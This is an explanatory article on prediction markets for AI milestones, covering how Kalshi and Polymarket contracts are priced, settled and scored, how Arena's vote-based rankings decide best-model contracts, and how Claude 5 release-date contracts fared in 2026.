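# Prediction markets on AI company milestones and AI regulation as forecasts of AI development

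## How an event contract works and what its price means

A prediction market is a venue where people trade event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens by a stated date, and nothing otherwise. Because the payout is fixed, the price can be read as an estimate of the event's probability. A $1 contract that costs 68 cents implies a probability of about 68%. Sport accounts for most of the trading, but the two best-known real-money venues, Kalshi and Polymarket, also list contracts on artificial intelligence. These cover which company will have the top-ranked model, when a model will come out, whether a company will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work), whether an AI law will pass, and when an AI company will go public. Anyone can see the prices without trading and use them as a running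 forecast of AI development. How well they serve that purpose depends a good deal on how the contracts work.

### From order to payout

Kalshi, an exchange overseen by the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), runs a contract on which company will have the best AI at the end of 2026. Under the rules reproduced in Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026*, the contract on Anthropic's Claude pays if Anthropic has the top-ranked model on 31 December on Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by blind votes between pairs of answers. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026), a Brazilian guide to the market, reported Claude at 66.2%, OpenAI's ChatGPT at 14.5% and xAI's Grok at 9.4% on 14 August 2026, with more than $8.72 million traded. PredictMarketCap's *AI Markets*, an aggregator page that copied Kalshi's listing, had shown Anthropic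 at 48% in March.

Suppose a reader in August puts Claude's chance at 75% and wants 100 contracts. She goes to the order book, the list of offers not yet taken. The best bid for a Claude "Yes" is 65 cents and the best ask is 68. The three-cent gap is the spread. Analysts usually quote the midpoint, 66.5 cents, as the market's probability, although she can't trade at that price right away. She can leave an order at 66 cents and hope somebody takes it, or pay 68 cents now.

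If she pays 68 cents each for 100 contracts, they cost $68 and Kalshi adds a fee. The formula that Kalshi filed with the CFTC is 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), rounded up to the next cent, where C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars. Her fee is 0.07 × 100 × 0.68 × 0.32, or $1.53. The fee is highest at a price of 50 cents and shrinks as the price nears zero or $1. River Markets, a trading-software vendor, still listed the 7% rate in August 2026, and a quarter of that rate for traders whose resting orders someone else takes. Polymarket US's *Trading Fee Schedule* sets a fee of 0.10% of the money paid, or about seven cents on the same order.

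Her total outlay on Kalshi is $69.53. If an Anthropic model tops Arena at the deadline, she receives $100, a profit of $30.47. Otherwise she loses the full $69.53. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the terms for a related contract on named models, sets the check for 10 a.m. Eastern time and requires payment by the following day unless the outcome is under review. Kalshi charges no settlement fee on a plain yes-or-no contract, according to its *Market Settlement*.

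A buyer can sell a contract before it settles. *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (2025), a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes a trade that day trader Foster McCoy made in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. McCoy thought other people were misreading the Arena rankings, so he bought contracts on Google's Gemini at around 40 cents and sold them within hours at 87 cents. He profited because other traders changed their minds that day, before anyone knew which model would finish the month on top.

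Every Yes contract has a matching No contract, and the pair is always worth $1 because one of the two must pay. A bid for one is therefore also an offer to sell the other. In the example in Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, a bid of 71 cents for Yes is also an offer of No at 29 cents, and an offer of Yes at 74 cents is also a bid of 26 cents for No. Only 5,010 Yes contracts are on offer at 74 cents, so a buyer who wants 10,000 at once must buy the rest at higher prices, which raises the displayed probability even though nothing about the event has changed. In a thin market, with little money and few traders, a small order is enough to do this.

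A market's size can be measured by volume, which counts every contract traded, or by open interest, which counts only the contracts still outstanding. If Ann buys 100 Yes contracts from Bob, who takes the No side, volume and open interest are both 100. When Ann sells her contracts to Carl, volume rises to 200 and open interest stays at 100. If Carl then sells them to Bob, Bob holds 100 Yes and 100 No contracts, and the exchange automatically swaps each pair for $1, according to Kalshi's *Order types*. Volume is now 300 and open interest is zero. Headlines almost always report volume. Some counts value each Kalshi contract at its $1 face value, so 1,000 Grok contracts bought at nine cents add $1,000 to the total, although the buyer paid $90.

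### What the price means

A buyer who pays p for a contract gains 1 − p if the event happens and loses p if it doesn't. If the buyer believes the chance of the event is q, the expected profit is q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p, which simplifies to q − p. For the reader above, who believes the chance is 75% and pays 69.53 cents, that is about five and a half cents per contract. Anyone who thinks the price is too low has a reason to buy, which pushes it up, and anyone who thinks it is too high has a reason to buy No.

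This pressure doesn't produce an exact figure, though. With a bid of 65 and an ask of 68, a Yes buyer must put Claude's chance above 69.5% to expect a profit after fees, and a No buyer, who pays 35 cents plus a fee of 1.6, must put it below 63.4%. Someone whose estimate lies between the two has no reason to take either offer. So a quoted 66.5% is compatible with a range of beliefs about six points wide, and the range is far wider in a thin market with a spread of 20 cents. Displayed odds can also add up to more or less than 100%. On the question of whether OpenAI or Anthropic would go public first, Lance! found Kalshi showing 90% for Anthropic and 13% for OpenAI.

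The case for taking prices seriously goes back to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that a price system gathers local and tacit knowledge that no central planner could assemble. In 2007, Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars published a statement that prediction markets could substantially improve public and private decisions, according to an analysis in Asterisk (2026) by a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus. In AI contracts, the dispersed knowledge can be very specific. One trader in the Hindustan Times story, a Harvard undergraduate, searches source files from Google's apps and its public code repositories for signs that a new Gemini model is near. His purchases move some of what he finds into the price, so others can use it without reading the code. Orders from another trader in the story, who described his method as "mostly instinct and 10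 minutes of research", also move the price.

The economist Charles Manski showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006) that the market price need not equal the traders' average belief. He assumed that traders care only about expected profit, and that they all have the same budget and stake all of it on whichever side looks underpriced. Suppose there are 100 such traders with $100 each. Sixty-six of them put Claude's chance at 70%, and the other 34 put it at 10%. At a price of 66 cents, the first group spends $6,600 on 10,000 Yes contracts, and the second group spends $3,400 on 10,000 No contracts at 34 cents each. The two sides match, so the market clears at 66 cents, but the average belief is 0.66 × 70% + 0.34 × 10%, or just under 50%.

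If the 66 now put the probability at 95% and the 34 put it at 60%, the average belief rises to 83%. The price is still 66 cents, because in this model it equals the share of traders whose belief lies above it. An outsider can infer from a price p only that the average belief lies between p² and 2p − p², which for 66 cents is about 44% to 88%.

In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006), Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz objected to Manski's assumption that traders stake everything they have on a small edge, which people seldom do. If traders are risk-averse in a standard way (logarithmic utility, under which a bet grows with the trader's edge and wealth), the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth. The first group of 100 traders would then produce a price near 50 cents instead of 66. Under a broad range of other assumptions about risk and belief, they found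 that prices were usually close to the mean belief, though sometimes biased.

Their answer seems the better guide to a busy market, but it still allows a price to be a poor forecast. An average weighted by wealth gives a person with $100,000 a thousand times the influence of one with $100, and Asterisk raises the possibility that some high-volume markets consist of a few people wagering thousands each. The average belief of a group can also be wrong. And a buyer's money sits idle until the deadline, which lowers prices for distant dates regardless of how likely the event is. The 66% on Claude is reasonable evidence that people with money at stake thought Anthropic the clear favourite, but the figure is too imprecise to rely on its second digit.

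### Who decides what happened

A contract pays only after resolution, the decision on whether the event occurred. The resolution criteria are the written rules for that decision, and the resolution source is the page, body or reporting that the decision is based on. Who applies the rules varies by venue.

On Kalshi, the company decides the outcome. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains that staff compare the rules with data from the named source, which takes from one hour to more than twelve. If the case is unclear, a committee of Kalshi's board can make a binding decision, or Kalshi can settle at the last traded price, according to Shepstone's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* (2026). A trader who disagrees has no formal appeal.

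Polymarket's international venue uses UMA, a cryptocurrency protocol, to decide how contracts resolve. Somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. In August 2025 UMA approved a change that restricts this step to approved parties, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). If nobody objects within about two hours, the proposal stands. An objector must post a bond of the same size, and the process then restarts with a new proposal. A second objection sends the question to a vote. According to Polymarket, the vote takes about 48 hours and follows a debate of 24 to 48 hours. Holders of UMA's token vote in proportion to their stake and can lose part of it if they side with the minority. The designers expect each voter to vote for the truth because they think the others will. But a voter who expects the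 majority to be wrong has a financial reason to vote with it anyway.

According to Shepstone, roughly 98.5% of markets never reach a vote. By her figures, a controlling share of the UMA tokens used to vote on the rest would have cost about $22 million early in 2026, far less than the roughly $330 million of traders' money that Polymarket held. Chepkova (2026) reported in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* that a Wall Street Journal analysis found some of the voters who ruled on disputed markets also held positions in them. On Polymarket's separate US exchange, the company's own staff decide outcomes instead of token holders.

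The disputes tend to be about the meaning of a single word. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket market on peace with Iran stalled because traders could not agree on whether an interim agreement counted as the "permanent" one the contract required (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). That February, Polymarket and Kalshi had both offered contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the Super Bowl halftime show. She came on stage, danced and perhaps mouthed some lyrics. Polymarket paid Yes in full, while Kalshi judged the case ambiguous and, by Shepstone's account, paid 26 cents for Yes and 74 for No. AI contracts use words such as "best", "release" and "announce", which leave similar room for disagreement.

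On Manifold, where people trade with play money, whoever writes a question normally resolves it. One user wrote the question *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025* and promised to copy the result of Kalshi's contract, except that two tied models would each count for half. Kalshi's rules break ties to produce one winner, so the two markets could have resolved differently. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform that collects and scores probability estimates without trading, staff resolve questions against published criteria.

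### Money, play money and scores

These arrangements give people different reasons to be careful. With real money, a trader who spots an error can earn something by correcting it, and can earn more when others are willing to risk more. However, real-money venues list what customers want to bet on, and they exclude some people who may be the best informed. Kalshi's rules for the Claude contract, for example, bar employees of the source agency and anyone with material non-public information. Play money removes the financial stake, and with it much of the reason to spend a week on research, but it lets Manifold accept questions from any user, even on obscure topics. On Metaculus, forecasters don't need to find a counterparty or tie up cash, so a forecast can run for decades at no cost to them, and wealth gives them no extra influence.

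All three kinds of forecast can be checked afterwards in the same two ways. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the events priced at 70% should happen. Checking it takes a large batch of similar forecasts, because one outcome can't show whether a forecast of 66% was calibrated. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The August price scores (0.66 − 1)² = 0.116 if Claude tops Arena on 31 December and (0.66 − 0)² = 0.436 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

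A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be uninformative. Suppose five of ten events happen. A forecaster who gives each event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which events are more likely, and her Brier score is 0.25. Another forecaster gives 80% to five of the events, four of which happen, and 20% to the rest, one of which happens. She is just as well calibrated, but her score is 0.16, which is better because lower scores are better, and she earned it by separating the likely events from the unlikely ones. Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is q but states p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q.

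### How much money is involved

Trading across AI contracts came to around $20 million in August 2025, according to the Hindustan Times story. In March 2026 PredictMarketCap counted $79.1 million across 550 AI markets. These figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the first covers a month of trading and the second is the total bet on a set of listed markets. PredictMarketCap also defines AI very broadly, including contracts on Nvidia's market value, SpaceX's share listing and layoffs in the technology industry. One layoffs contract accounted for $7.5 million of the total, while a contract on AI regulation by 2027 had drawn $33,000. The site's odds also call for caution, since it listed OpenAI at 49%, Anthropic at 49% and Google at 45% for the leading company in March 2026, which cannot all be right if only one company can win.

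DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) gives newer figures for the monthly best-model contracts, the busiest part of the field. The contracts for August 2025 to October 2026 drew about $214 million across both venues, some $202 million of it on Polymarket. That total is less than the one disputed market on Iran attracted. Monthly volume fell from $36.8 million for the December 2025 contracts to $4.3 million for those of October 2026, and the November 2026 contracts had drawn about $1.95 million by the 24th of that month. Interest in AI was not falling over that period, so the decline suggests that volume depends on what traders find worth betting on.

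### Three questions for every contract

Readers can judge an event contract by asking whether anyone can determine if the event happened, whether the price carries information, and whether the event would reveal anything about what AI systems can do. A contract can do well on one of these tests and fail another.

Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027 stood at 12% on 3 June 2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027* (2026). Only about $78,000 had been traded over the contract's whole life, so a handful of traders may have set the price. Yes wins if OpenAI or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence". A plain statement from the company would be easy to verify, unlike a half-joking remark by an executive. The rules rely on both OpenAI's own information and press reports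 but don't cover what happens if the two conflict. The 12% is a forecast only of the announcement. OpenAI could build a system that most researchers would call AGI and not announce it, or, because the contract doesn't define AGI, it could make the announcement under a loose definition of its own.

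## Which company has the best AI model

"Best" is as vague a word as "AGI", but Kalshi and Polymarket settle their best-model contracts by which model leads Arena's text leaderboard at a stated minute on a stated day, so anyone can check the outcome online. It is harder to say what first place means, because that depends on how Arena scores models and on rules that a headline such as "Claude favoured at 66%" leaves out.

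### The rules behind "best"

For contracts ending on 31 December 2026, Polymarket checks Arena's table at noon Eastern time, two hours after Kalshi, according to DeFi Rate, so a model that took the lead at 11 a.m. could win on Polymarket but not on Kalshi. If Arena's site is down at noon, Polymarket waits for it to return. If it never does, Polymarket's monthly contract resolves to "Other", while its year-long contract uses an unnamed second source, according to the rules in Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* A new model counts only once Arena lists it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 joined the text board on 2 October, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), two days too late to count for the September contracts.

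Polymarket's monthly contracts are on companies, while Kalshi's are on named models, although Kalshi's year-end contract on Claude goes by company. A copy of Kalshi's February 2026 prices in Solflare's *What will be the top AI model this month?* had claude-opus-4-6-thinking, the version of Anthropic's model that reasons at length before it answers, at 73% and the plain claude-opus-4-6, which won, at 10%. Traders who paid 73 cents for the thinking version because they expected Anthropic to lead lost their whole stake, even though Anthropic did lead. In July, September and October 2026, no model on Kalshi's list finished first, so every Yes buyer lost. On Polymarket, Anthropic won in July and September and Google won in October. Adding up Kalshi's prices for the Claude models therefore doesn't give Anthropic's chance of winning, because the winning model may not have a contract.

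Ties are common because Arena's scores carry a margin of error. Kalshi's terms for named models use a column called Rank (UB), for "upper bound". A model's rank is one plus the number of clearly better models, meaning those whose margin lies entirely above its own. Several models can therefore share first place. In October 2025 LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* ranked both Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,451 points, and Claude Opus 4.1, with 1,446, first. Kalshi breaks such ties by score, then by number of votes, then by earlier release. Polymarket goes by score, including decimals that Arena doesn't display, and then by the alphabetical order of company names, so Google would beat xAI.

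The model with the highest score always has rank one, since no other model can be clearly better than it. A contract that goes by rank and breaks ties by score therefore always picks the top scorer. Some older contracts had no such tie-break. Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*, a listing of Kalshi's contract for that year, states that a tie on Rank (UB) would make every contract resolve No. Gemini cost 98 cents at the time of the listing. If the table on 31 December had looked like October's, a buyer would have lost the full 98 cents even though Gemini was on top. Kalshi's *TOPAI*, the terms for a contract on whether an organisation will lead on any day before a deadline, also excludes ties.

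Even a contract's title can mislead. Polymarket ran a $2 million contract for December 2025 on which company had the second-best model, and Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of December?* shows that Google won it. Google also won the contract for the best model. It could win both because the second-best contract went to the owner of the second-placed model, and Google owned the top two models.

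### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena counts only the votes that visitors cast before it shows them the models' names. To these votes it fits a Bradley–Terry model, a method of ranking from paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each AI model gets a score R, and the probability that a voter prefers A's answer to B's is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Arena looks for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. If model A wins 60 of its 100 votes against model B, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, which corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70.4 points. If B also wins 60 of 100 votes against model C, A scores about 141 points above C. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. This lets Arena put hundreds of models on one scale without showing voters every pair.

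The gaps at the top of the table are much smaller than 70 points. On 18 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,526 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,521. The best Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 1,507. With a 5-point lead, Carbon would win 1/(1 + 10^(−5/400)), or 50.7%, of votes against Argon. Its 19-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 gives 52.7%, so voters would prefer Claude's answer in about 47 of 100 comparisons. Despite this small difference, a contract on the leading company pays $1 for Google and nothing for Anthropic.

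Gaps this small also take many votes to establish. The share of wins in n direct comparisons has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, so separating 50.7% from 50% by two standard errors would take about 19,000 votes. Fewer direct votes may be enough, because Arena's ratings also use each model's votes against other models. Arena had collected 9.19 million votes on 422 models by then, or about 44,000 appearances per model on average. But a month's contract may depend on a model added a week ago, with far fewer votes.

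### Style control and the GPT-5 trade

Voters like long, well-formatted answers. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group then running Arena, asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high and Claude so low. To separate the effect of style on votes from the effect of the model itself, it added terms to the Bradley–Terry regression for differences in length and in formatting such as headings, bold type and lists. This changed the ranking. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

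Arena now applies style control by default, but the main contracts on both venues use the ranking without it, so the company at the top of the default leaderboard may not be the one that wins the contract. For December 2025, Polymarket also offered a contract based on the ranking with style control, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*. The two contracts could have resolved to different companies.

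In his GPT-5 trade of August 2025, Foster McCoy bought Gemini at about 40 cents and sold at 87. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records GPT-5 on the text board on 7 August, and other traders misread the leaderboard as good news for OpenAI. The Hindustan Times story doesn't explain how they misread it, but they most likely overlooked the style-control setting, since a GPT-5 lead in the default view would not have counted in the contract.

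The story puts McCoy's winnings at $10,000, which looks like his proceeds from the sale rather than his profit. His $4,500 stake would buy about 11,250 contracts at 40 cents each. Selling them at 87 cents would bring in about $9,800, a gain of roughly $5,300. He was also right about the outcome, as Gemini 2.5 Pro won Kalshi's August contract.

Anyone who took the 40% as a forecast before the correction would have concluded that Google had probably lost its lead. The same week, Elon Musk's posts praising his company's Grok sent the Grok price up more than 500% within hours, and it then fell nearly all the way back. Traders correct such errors quickly when they can profit from doing so, but an outsider who sees a single price can't tell whether they have done so yet.

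### The 2026 race in prices

Prices in the 2025 markets swung widely. Kalshi's year-end contract opened in November 2024 with ChatGPT as the favourite, Grok reached 35% for two weeks in March 2025, and Gemini passed 91% after Google released Gemini 3 that autumn. In late December, *Prediction markets* (Kubinec, 2025) reported that Polymarket prices implied a 74% chance that Google would have the best model at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance that it would at the end of June.

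Google won in January. Claude Opus 4.6 then put Anthropic in front, and Anthropic won every monthly Polymarket contract from February to September. DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026) describes February and March as Anthropic's first consecutive wins since the market began. By 24 March, when Claude models held the top two places, PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026) reported Anthropic's price as 97% for the end of that month and 57% for June. The table gives the squared error of each price, and the two prices from June come from CryptoSlate's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* (2026) and Struct's *Will Zai have the best AI model*.

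| Date of price | Contract | Company and price | Winner | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | End of March | Google, 74% | Anthropic | 0.548 |
| Late December 2025 | End of June | Google, 65% | Anthropic | 0.423 |
| 24 March 2026 | End of March | Anthropic, 96.9% | Anthropic | 0.001 |
| 24 March 2026 | End of June | Anthropic, 56.7% | Anthropic | 0.187 |
| 15 June 2026 | End of June | Anthropic, 89.9% | Anthropic | 0.010 |
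| About 19 June 2026 | End of June | Anthropic, 96% | Anthropic | 0.002 |

Both December prices did worse than a flat 50% forecast, which would have scored 0.25. The model family that took the lead in February still held it in June, so the two misses are effectively one and don't show that the market was badly calibrated. Anthropic's 57% price for June makes the market look slightly more accurate than it was. The four largest prices on that contract added up to 116%, and scaling them down to 100% leaves Anthropic at 49%, for an error of 0.26.

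The late prices were excellent, but by then the leaderboard showed who was ahead, and the only open question was whether another model would overtake the leader within days. Simply predicting that the current leader will win again also works well over short periods. In the 15 monthly Polymarket results from August 2025 to October 2026, the previous month's winner won again in 12 of 14 cases, the winner from three months earlier in 8 of 12, and the winner from six months earlier in only 2 of 9. The sample is tiny and the cases overlap, but the December price of 74% for Google, then the leader, was not far from what this rule would suggest over three months, while the 65% price for June was far too high for a lead that had to last six.

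Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its most advanced model for general use, on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered it to suspend access for foreigners on national security grounds, and Anthropic withdrew the model, which returned worldwide on 1 July. The order had little lasting effect on Polymarket's odds, although Lance! suggested that news like this can completely change a model's chance of finishing the year on top. On 15 June, Polymarket gave Anthropic an 89.9% chance of having the best model at the end of the month, and about four days later it gave 96%. These two prices can't show whether the market dipped on the day of the order, but traders soon stopped worrying about it. They had good reason, since Anthropic didn't need Fable 5 to stay first. Its claude-opus-4-6-thinking won Kalshi's June contract, as it had in March, April and May.

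Kalshi's year-end contract moved more slowly. Solflare's copy of the listing showed Claude at 51% in early April, slightly above its March price, and the mid-August price of 66.2% is too old to use as a current forecast. Google won the October contract, and on 24 November Polymarket priced it at 97.25% for the end of that month, against 1.45% for Anthropic. Gemini 4 models held the top three places on the leaderboard. DeFi Rate listed Gemini 4 Carbon as the leader in Kalshi's December market but showed no price for it, and Polymarket had not yet opened its December contract. Based on the leaderboard alone, Google looks like the clear favourite for 31 December.

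### Taste, tuning and private tests

One complaint about Arena is that its rankings depend on what voters can judge. Asterisk objects that Arena relies on votes instead of objective task scores and that AI experts don't consider it credible. A voter can tell which of two emails reads better, but is less likely to notice an error in a long proof or a security hole in a program. Arena is fairly open about this limitation. Its text board carries the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", and it runs separate boards for coding and other work. Kalshi and Polymarket use the word "best" without that qualification.

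A different group of voters can also produce a different winner. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also fits a Bradley–Terry model to side-by-side votes and adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. The leaderboard ranked GPT-5 Chat first and Claude Opus 4.1 second on 20 September 2025. Ten days later, Gemini 2.5 Pro won the September contract.

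The other complaint is that companies can optimize for the score itself. In May 2025 the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on how easy it had been to tune a version of the company's Llama 4 Maverick model for Arena. Meta's public release did not have that tuning. Shortly before, the preprint *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) had reported that some companies tested several private versions of a model on Arena and published only the best score, and that Meta alone had tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, against 30% for 83 open-weight models combined. Companies with more data on what voters ask and prefer can fit their models to it. The preprint also reported that Arena retired many models without notice, which makes comparisons among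 the rest less reliable.

Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result even when no version is better than the others. If a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of about 5 points, the highest score will be nearly 8 points too high on average.

Arena disputes the size of this effect. Its *Our response* calls the preprint's illustration arbitrary because the result depends on a variance that the critics chose. By Arena's analysis, private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the gain fades to nothing as new visitors vote on the released model. This is reassuring about models that have been public for months, but less so about contracts, because the venues take one reading at one minute, possibly days after a model arrives. Kalshi's terms set no minimum number of votes. Eleven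 points is more than twice Carbon's lead over Argon in November. Fifty private tests is a lot, but a smaller gain could decide a close month.

None of this shows that any company has engineered a monthly win. Claude Opus 4.6 led for months, long enough for new votes to correct for a lucky early score. The worry applies mostly when a new model has a narrow lead, which is also when the market price is most uncertain.

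### Rank, level and speed

Asterisk's other objection is that Kalshi's weekly contracts cover too short a period to inform decisions. A company choosing an AI supplier for a year gains little from knowing who will lead on Friday. Polymarket has offered an even shorter contract, on whether claude-opus-4-6-thinking would be first on 17 April 2026. Struct's *Will claude-opus-4-6-thinking be the best AI model on April 17, 2026?* reports 323 traders and $51,110 in volume.

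Such contracts settle fast, so traders get their money back and learn from mistakes, and researchers get many outcomes to score. But they tell a buyer of AI models little that is new, because over a few days the leaderboard itself is nearly as good a guide as the price. The longer contracts cover a more useful period, but their prices were poor forecasts. Even a perfect year-end forecast would leave out most of what a buyer needs to know. In Arena's own price comparison, from a date in 2026 when Claude models led, Fable 5 was first with 1,506 points and cost $40 per million tokens (fragments of words), while Opus 4.6 had 1,505 points and cost $20. At twice the price, Fable 5 would have won 50.1% of votes against Opus 4.6.

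A more basic limit for forecasting AI development as a whole is that a contract on rank pays according to the order of the companies, regardless of how good their models are. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two models' scores, so adding 200 points to every model changes no prediction and no winner. The same company could finish first, and the same contract would pay, whether all the companies doubled their pace next year or made no progress.

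Google won in October 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and again in October 2026, after it had announced Gemini 4, but the contract's result was the same in both months. Anthropic won every month from March to June 2026, a period in which it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April and Fable 5 in June. On the November leaderboard, those two models and Opus 4.6 were still within three points of one another. The newer models may be better mainly at work that everyday chat doesn't involve, or voters may not be able to see the improvement. A steady price on Anthropic from March to June would have been correct, but readers could not have learned from it what the new models could do.

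Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024) announced contracts on the "difference in capability" between the best OpenAI model and the best Google model, measured in points. A set of these contracts at different thresholds would show whether traders expected a small or large gap, which a contract on first place can't do. They would still miss any progress that the two companies made together, because the gap wouldn't change if both gained 50 points. Contracts on whether a model will reach a fixed Arena score come closer to measuring the level of capability, though even those scores are set by comparison with other models.

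## Model release dates and traders with inside knowledge

Traders betting on a release date also have to guess what the company will call the model, although such a contract looks simpler than one on rank because a model is either open to the public or it isn't. On 2 February 2026, Polymarket's contract on whether Anthropic would release Claude 5 by 31 March stood at 86%, after a version string, the label software uses to identify a model, had leaked. Three days later Anthropic released a new model but named it Claude Opus 4.6. Traders who had bought Yes because of the leak and held until the contract ended lost their whole stake.

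### What counted as Claude 5

Polymarket used the same rules for a series of Claude 5 release deadlines, and Struct's *Will Claude 5 be released by May 31, 2026?* reproduces them. A model qualifies if it is "a product explicitly named Claude 5" or if people recognise it as the successor to Claude 4 in the way that Claude 3 succeeded Claude 2. Anything labelled "Claude 4.5 or similar" is excluded, which rules out Opus 4.6. Private access doesn't count, but an open beta or a waiting list that anyone can join does. Anthropic's own information is the main resolution source, with press reports as a check.

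No model met those terms by 31 March, so the answer was No. *Will Claude 5 be released by March 31, 2026?*, a page on the settled market, lists a last price of 3.6% for Yes and a volume of $997,000. It dates the settlement to 25 March, which can't be right for a No, since Anthropic still had six days to release a model. By 25 April, Orrery's *Will Claude 5 be released by June 30, 2026?* showed the March contract at zero. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, ten weeks after the deadline.

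By then traders had made the opposite mistake and priced a release too low. Orrery had the 30 June contract at 17% on 25 April, down from about 40% a few days earlier, although Fable 5 came out 45 days later. The 31 May contract was more accurate. BetaPoly's *Claude 5 released by…?* (2025), a play-money copy of Polymarket's listings, showed it at 6%, and no Claude 5 appeared that month.

| Date of price | Contract | Price of Yes | What happened | Squared error |
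|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Polymarket, by 31 March | 86% | No Claude 5 in time | 0.740 |
| Late March | Polymarket, by 31 March | 3.6% | No Claude 5 in time | 0.001 |
| 25 April | Polymarket, by 30 June | 17% | Fable 5 on 9 June | 0.689 |
| About 8 June | Kalshi, before 1 July | 62% | Fable 5 on 9 June | 0.144 |

The errors for April and June assume that Claude Fable 5 counts as Claude 5. That seems the natural reading, though a trader could argue that the different name means it doesn't count. If it does count, the February and April prices were both much less accurate than a constant forecast of 50%.

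The Kalshi price comes from Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Claude 5?*, a copy of a contract on "a model called Claude 5 or greater". The listing gives OpenAI as the source for verifying Anthropic's release, presumably a leftover from another contract. It also shows 99% for a release before 1 September but only 88% for one before 1 October, although any model released before September is also out before October. At those prices, a trader could buy Yes for October at 88 cents and No for September at one cent, and be sure of collecting at least $1. Traders in a busy market would soon close that gap. The listing probably mixes trades from different days, so the 62% is only a rough guide to what traders thought on the eve of the release.

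### The company picks the name and the date

If Anthropic had numbered its February model 5, the March contract would probably have paid Yes, even though the model would have been the same. The contract's payout depends on the version number, which reflects a marketing decision as much as a step in capability. Arena's voters could later barely tell Fable 5 from Opus 4.6.

Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro and went on to Gemini 4, so a contract naming Gemini 3.5 Pro would pay No however good the newer models are. Contract writers can try to avoid this problem by using a broader category, but then someone has to decide what belongs in it. A Polymarket contract on the next "Mythos-class" model, named after Anthropic's Claude Mythos, leaves that decision to Anthropic. According to Struct (2026), a model qualifies if its official name includes "Mythos" or if Anthropic officially describes it in such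 terms. Only 28 people had traded the contract, for about $1,000.

Companies also choose their release dates. *Anthropic's Decision on Claude Mythos* (Miller, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Anthropic was holding the model back because of how capable it was. Someone who watched only release dates that month might have concluded that progress was slow, when the model's capability was the reason for the delay. A launch shows that the company has some kind of working model, but the absence of a launch could mean that training failed, that the model is too dangerous or too expensive to offer, or that the company is waiting for a rival to move first.

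Release plans also change late, which limits how much information even a well-placed insider can add to a price. OpenAI intended to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved the release after internal safety tests. An employee who knew of the plan and bought Yes on an October release would have lost money.

Sometimes a government, not the company, decides when a model is available. After the US government's order of 12 June led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, Polymarket opened a contract on when US customers would get it back. It drew 370 traders and $53,000, according to Struct (2026). On 1 July, the day the model returned, Orrery (2026) showed the price at 99 cents, up 74.9 points in 24 hours. So a day earlier, traders had put the chance of a return by the 3 July deadline at about 24%. The price did not yet reflect any agreement Anthropic and the officials had reached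 by then.

### Traces in code and catalogues

Before a company launches a model, engineers add the model's name to apps and code libraries, writers draft documentation, and cloud providers prepare a catalogue entry. Some of this work is visible from outside, and the Harvard undergraduate who trades on Gemini looks for signs of it in Google's files. Posts by staff can also be hints, though they are harder to interpret.

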